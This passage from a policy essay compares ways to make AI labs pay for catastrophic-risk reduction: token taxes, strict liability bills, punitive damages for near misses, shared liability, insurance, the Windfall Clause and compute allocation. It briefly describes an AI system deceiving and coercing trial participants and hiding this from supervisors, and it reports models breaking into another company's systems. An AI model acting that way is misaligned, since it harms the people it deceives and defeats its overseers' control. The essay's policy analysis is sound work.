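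Irwin and colleagues expect companies may pass the tax on to customers, and some users on tight budgets may stop using their products. To the extent that customers pay the tax, it follows the benefit principle. But it would raise nothing from a model that escapes before release, and a company could avoid it by running an open model on its own machines.

Irwin and colleagues compare their proposed token tax with a tax on computing operations. If a lab finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, its compute tax halves while its token tax stays the same. They consider this an advantage of the token tax, because the output still replaces as much human work. Both taxes are flawed as charges for catastrophic risk, because the compute tax falls even though the more efficient model is no safer, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of danger.

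Most proposals to tax AI use would spend the money on something other than safety. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in the US House of Representatives to tax AI companies on tokens or revenue if AI causes mass unemployment. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Amodei and the Californian politician Tom Steyer have each proposed a token tax, and that Steyer would put the revenue into a public investment fund. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends an AI tax partly as compensation for the data and labour that companies took from the public to train their models. Paying any such compensation would not fulfil the companies' separate duty to reduce catastrophic risk.

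### Strict liability

Under ordinary American law, a person injured by an AI system usually has to show that the developer was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts drop this requirement for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Frontier AI might qualify, but courts rarely add new activities.

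A legislature could make developers of the largest general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophes. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, that would do so if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified copies.

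This applies the contribution principle through law. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, since a jury does not have to decide how careful an AI lab should have been. It also gives labs a reason to look for new safety measures, whereas a negligence rule only requires them to adopt established ones. Shareholders would bear the cost first, and customers would pay some of it through higher prices.

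The bill exempts infrastructure providers, so a cloud company that rented chips to a lab it knew was reckless would owe nothing under the new rule, although victims could still sue it for negligence. The exemption keeps lawsuits simple, but another policy would have to cover the supplier's share of the duty.

An Illinois bill takes nearly the opposite approach. The original version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a lab had published both and was careless but not reckless, its victims would bear their own losses. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill.

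Even the strictest liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage. If it sold everything at full value, it could pay victims only one-fifth of their losses. They would probably get less, because few investors would pay full price for a company that had just caused such a disaster. For comparison, Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

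The limit also weakens the lab's reason to be careful. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the whole risk would therefore be well worth it for the public but would lose money for the lab's shareholders. If the disaster were human extinction, the lab would not pay even the $1 trillion, because nobody would be left to collect it.

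### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging labs when their AI systems cause harm short of a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and it might have done far more damage with a more ambitious goal.

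Suppose the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would have the lab pay this as punitive damages of $20 million per participant, on top of the $100,000. The lab would then pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens, while it is still solvent. Of all the liability rules, this one best fits a duty based on imposing risk.

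The figure would need to be higher if most such gambles never reached a court. If only one in ten did, labs would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion of risk.

The sum is 200 times the ordinary damages, and American courts are reluctant to award punitive damages at such a high multiple. They also usually require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. Trout doubts it, and adds that juries' estimates of the risk would vary wildly. A lab facing such unpredictable damages might decide that lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

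Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a good defence of using estimates, but it does not make a jury's figure easier for a lab to predict.

The method also depends on near misses. Some failures do give warning, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without causing a catastrophe, but the worst might not. And a lab could train its models to avoid small, visible accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would set higher damages where precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

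It is odd for a hundred people to receive $2 billion in punitive damages for a danger that threatened everyone. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislation could send part of the damages to an AI safety fund. That money would then pay for prevention, which seems the better use of most of the sum.

### Making labs liable for one another

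Under Friedman's proposal, the other labs would pay what the responsible lab could not. He borrows the idea from American insurance, where the surviving insurers in a state cover a failed insurer's customers. A formula would set each lab's share according to its risk, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose the other three labs account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk. They would owe $2 trillion, $1.2 trillion and $800 billion of the missing $4 trillion. If the safest of them were worth only $500 billion, another company's mistake would bankrupt it, and the victims would still be $300 billion short.

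Friedman mainly wants to change what labs do before a disaster. A lab that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to watch that competitor, share safety tools with it and press it to accept outside audits. Labs understand one another's work better than most regulators do. Some of this cooperation might look like a cartel, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law. A regulator would then need to make sure labs did not use safety meetings to fix prices.

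A careful lab could object to paying for other labs' carelessness, as Dawn did when she had to help pay for Tim's. Sharing the bill is partly justified because all the labs contribute to the race that makes each of them hurry, but this covers only the part of the damage that the race explains. Charging by revenue also penalises a lab for being popular rather than for being dangerous. The careful lab's payment is easier to defend as a loan, as Friedman suggests, although a bankrupt company may never repay it.

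Sharing the bill could also make each lab less careful. Friedman would limit this by making the other labs pay only after the responsible lab had paid all it could. He hesitates to apply the rule without exceptions, because a lab might go bankrupt just before finishing research that would make AI much safer. He also points out that labs can already take risks at other people's expense, since victims bear whatever a bankrupt lab can't pay.

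### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has divided the cost of a nuclear accident in the United States into layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the first layer, which insurers cover, at about $500 million. The nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion or so, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. Private layers of the same size would cover less than 0.3% of a $5 trillion AI disaster, so an AI version of the act would need much larger ones.

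Trout would make developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a cap and require them to insure against that liability. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. He argues that the lab that succeeds may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and that a premium would reflect an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the lab's own. He also cites nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and recommend improvements. The nuclear industry's own safety body once took its unheeded warnings to a power company's board and to the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

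Trout argues that a liability cap set well above what a lab could afford, with insurance to match, would make the lab pay more than it does now, because bankruptcy already limits what it pays. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make labs any more careful.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and a regulator can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, with no cap. He too would require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A lab could not release its model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital to do without one.

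For disasters that no insurer could cover, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because someone other than the lab will bear most of the loss under either plan. The important question is whether the lab pays for that protection in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that a well-designed state backstop can work like a tax on risk, while a badly designed one encourages recklessness. The nuclear scheme's fees were a crude version of such a tax. Trout notes that the government based them on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator paid no less for running the plant more safely.

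Trout proposes a fee on each large AI training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger. If they put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $5 billion. If extinction were priced the same way, even a 0.01% risk would mean a fee of about $330 billion for the United States alone, on Jones's figures. A fee that large would in effect forbid the training, which may be the right result if the estimate is right. Only the fee and the research it funds would help against extinction.

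### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The size of the gift depends on how a company's annual profit compares with the output of the whole world economy:

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
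| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion (about $24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion.

The clause applies the benefit principle, and shareholders would bear most of the cost. The promise costs a company little while large profits are unlikely. If the company in the example had a 1% chance of such profits four decades later, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms. Because the cost is low when the promise is made, O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law would allow it. Directors may make a promise that is reasonable at the time, just as they may grant share options that later turn out to be worth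 billions.

If chip makers signed the clause, it would already apply to one of them, Nvidia. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the obligation starts at $120 billion of profit. Nvidia's profit is running at $261 billion a year, so it would owe about $1.4 billion annually, more than Shulman and Thornley's whole budget for AI. Anthropic would owe nothing while it makes a loss.

O'Keefe and colleagues grant that a tax might be better overall, but their clause needs the consent of only a few companies and could send money abroad more easily than a national tax. They worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. They also want the money to benefit humanity in general, with particular attention to the harms of AI, so safety research would have to compete with help for people who have lost their jobs.

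### Customers or capability research

While computing power is scarce, money alone does not make more chips available for safety work. Gan models a lab that initially uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 5% for safety research and 50% for capability research, which makes models more powerful. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time.

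Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays better models. It also delays the end of development, when the half of the compute used for capability research becomes available to customers.

Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends on how much compute customers could use once development ends. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers prevents more danger per unit of lost service if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute. At 95%, it prevents about a third more than taking it from research. At 45%, the share customers started with, taking it from research has an advantage of about the same size.

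Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Under that limit, putting a constant share of nearly 15% of compute into safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Shifting more of the safety work to the start lowers the probability further, because early discoveries protect against everything that follows. The best such plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety, lets the share fall back to 5% about halfway through, and cuts the probability to 51%.

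These figures are illustrative rather than predictive. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the division of compute. The 63.5% threshold also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. Under one assumption it drops to 43%, and under another it rises so high that research should always give up compute. Research should also always give up compute if capability research uses more than 64% of it. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, which favours slowing research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research alone may be below 64%.

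The model also includes only one lab, with a deadline standing in for its rivals, and has no prices. Gan asks which source of compute is efficient, not who should bear the loss. If customers were the efficient source, the contribution principle would still place most of the cost on the lab. The lab could satisfy both efficiency and the contribution principle by taking the compute from customers and cutting their bills to match the worse service, so that its shareholders paid.

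### Who should control the money

If a lab may not choose its own evaluators, it also should not control the fund that pays them. A regulator could collect the money from all the labs, appoint the evaluators and decide which lab each one examines. The labs would have no vote on the appointments or assignments.

Research grants are a harder case, because the labs know a lot about which problems need solving. Trout would give them a say by matching their contributions with public money. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four labs each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public. If one lab gives $4 million alone, the project receives only that $4 million. The formula rewards research that several labs find useful, so it would be a good way to distribute part of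 the fund. It would be a bad way to distribute the whole fund, since the labs could all prefer research that also improves their products, and none might want to pay for evidence that they should stop.

A levy can give the government a financial interest in the industry it regulates. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quotes the objection that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. A fund financed by a chip tax would have a milder version of the same conflict, because its income would rise with chip sales. Irwin and colleagues make a related comparison with states that depend on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. A legislature could reduce the conflict by fixing the fund's budget for several years, whatever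 the tax raised, and sending any surplus to the treasury.

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the windfall to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the developers who sign up. The last condition makes sense for a voluntary promise, because a company can refuse to make it. A tax does not need the payers' approval. A fund financed by a tax could therefore have trustees from exposed countries that pay nothing, as the ozone fund's committee does, and exclude anyone who works for a lab or owns shares in one.
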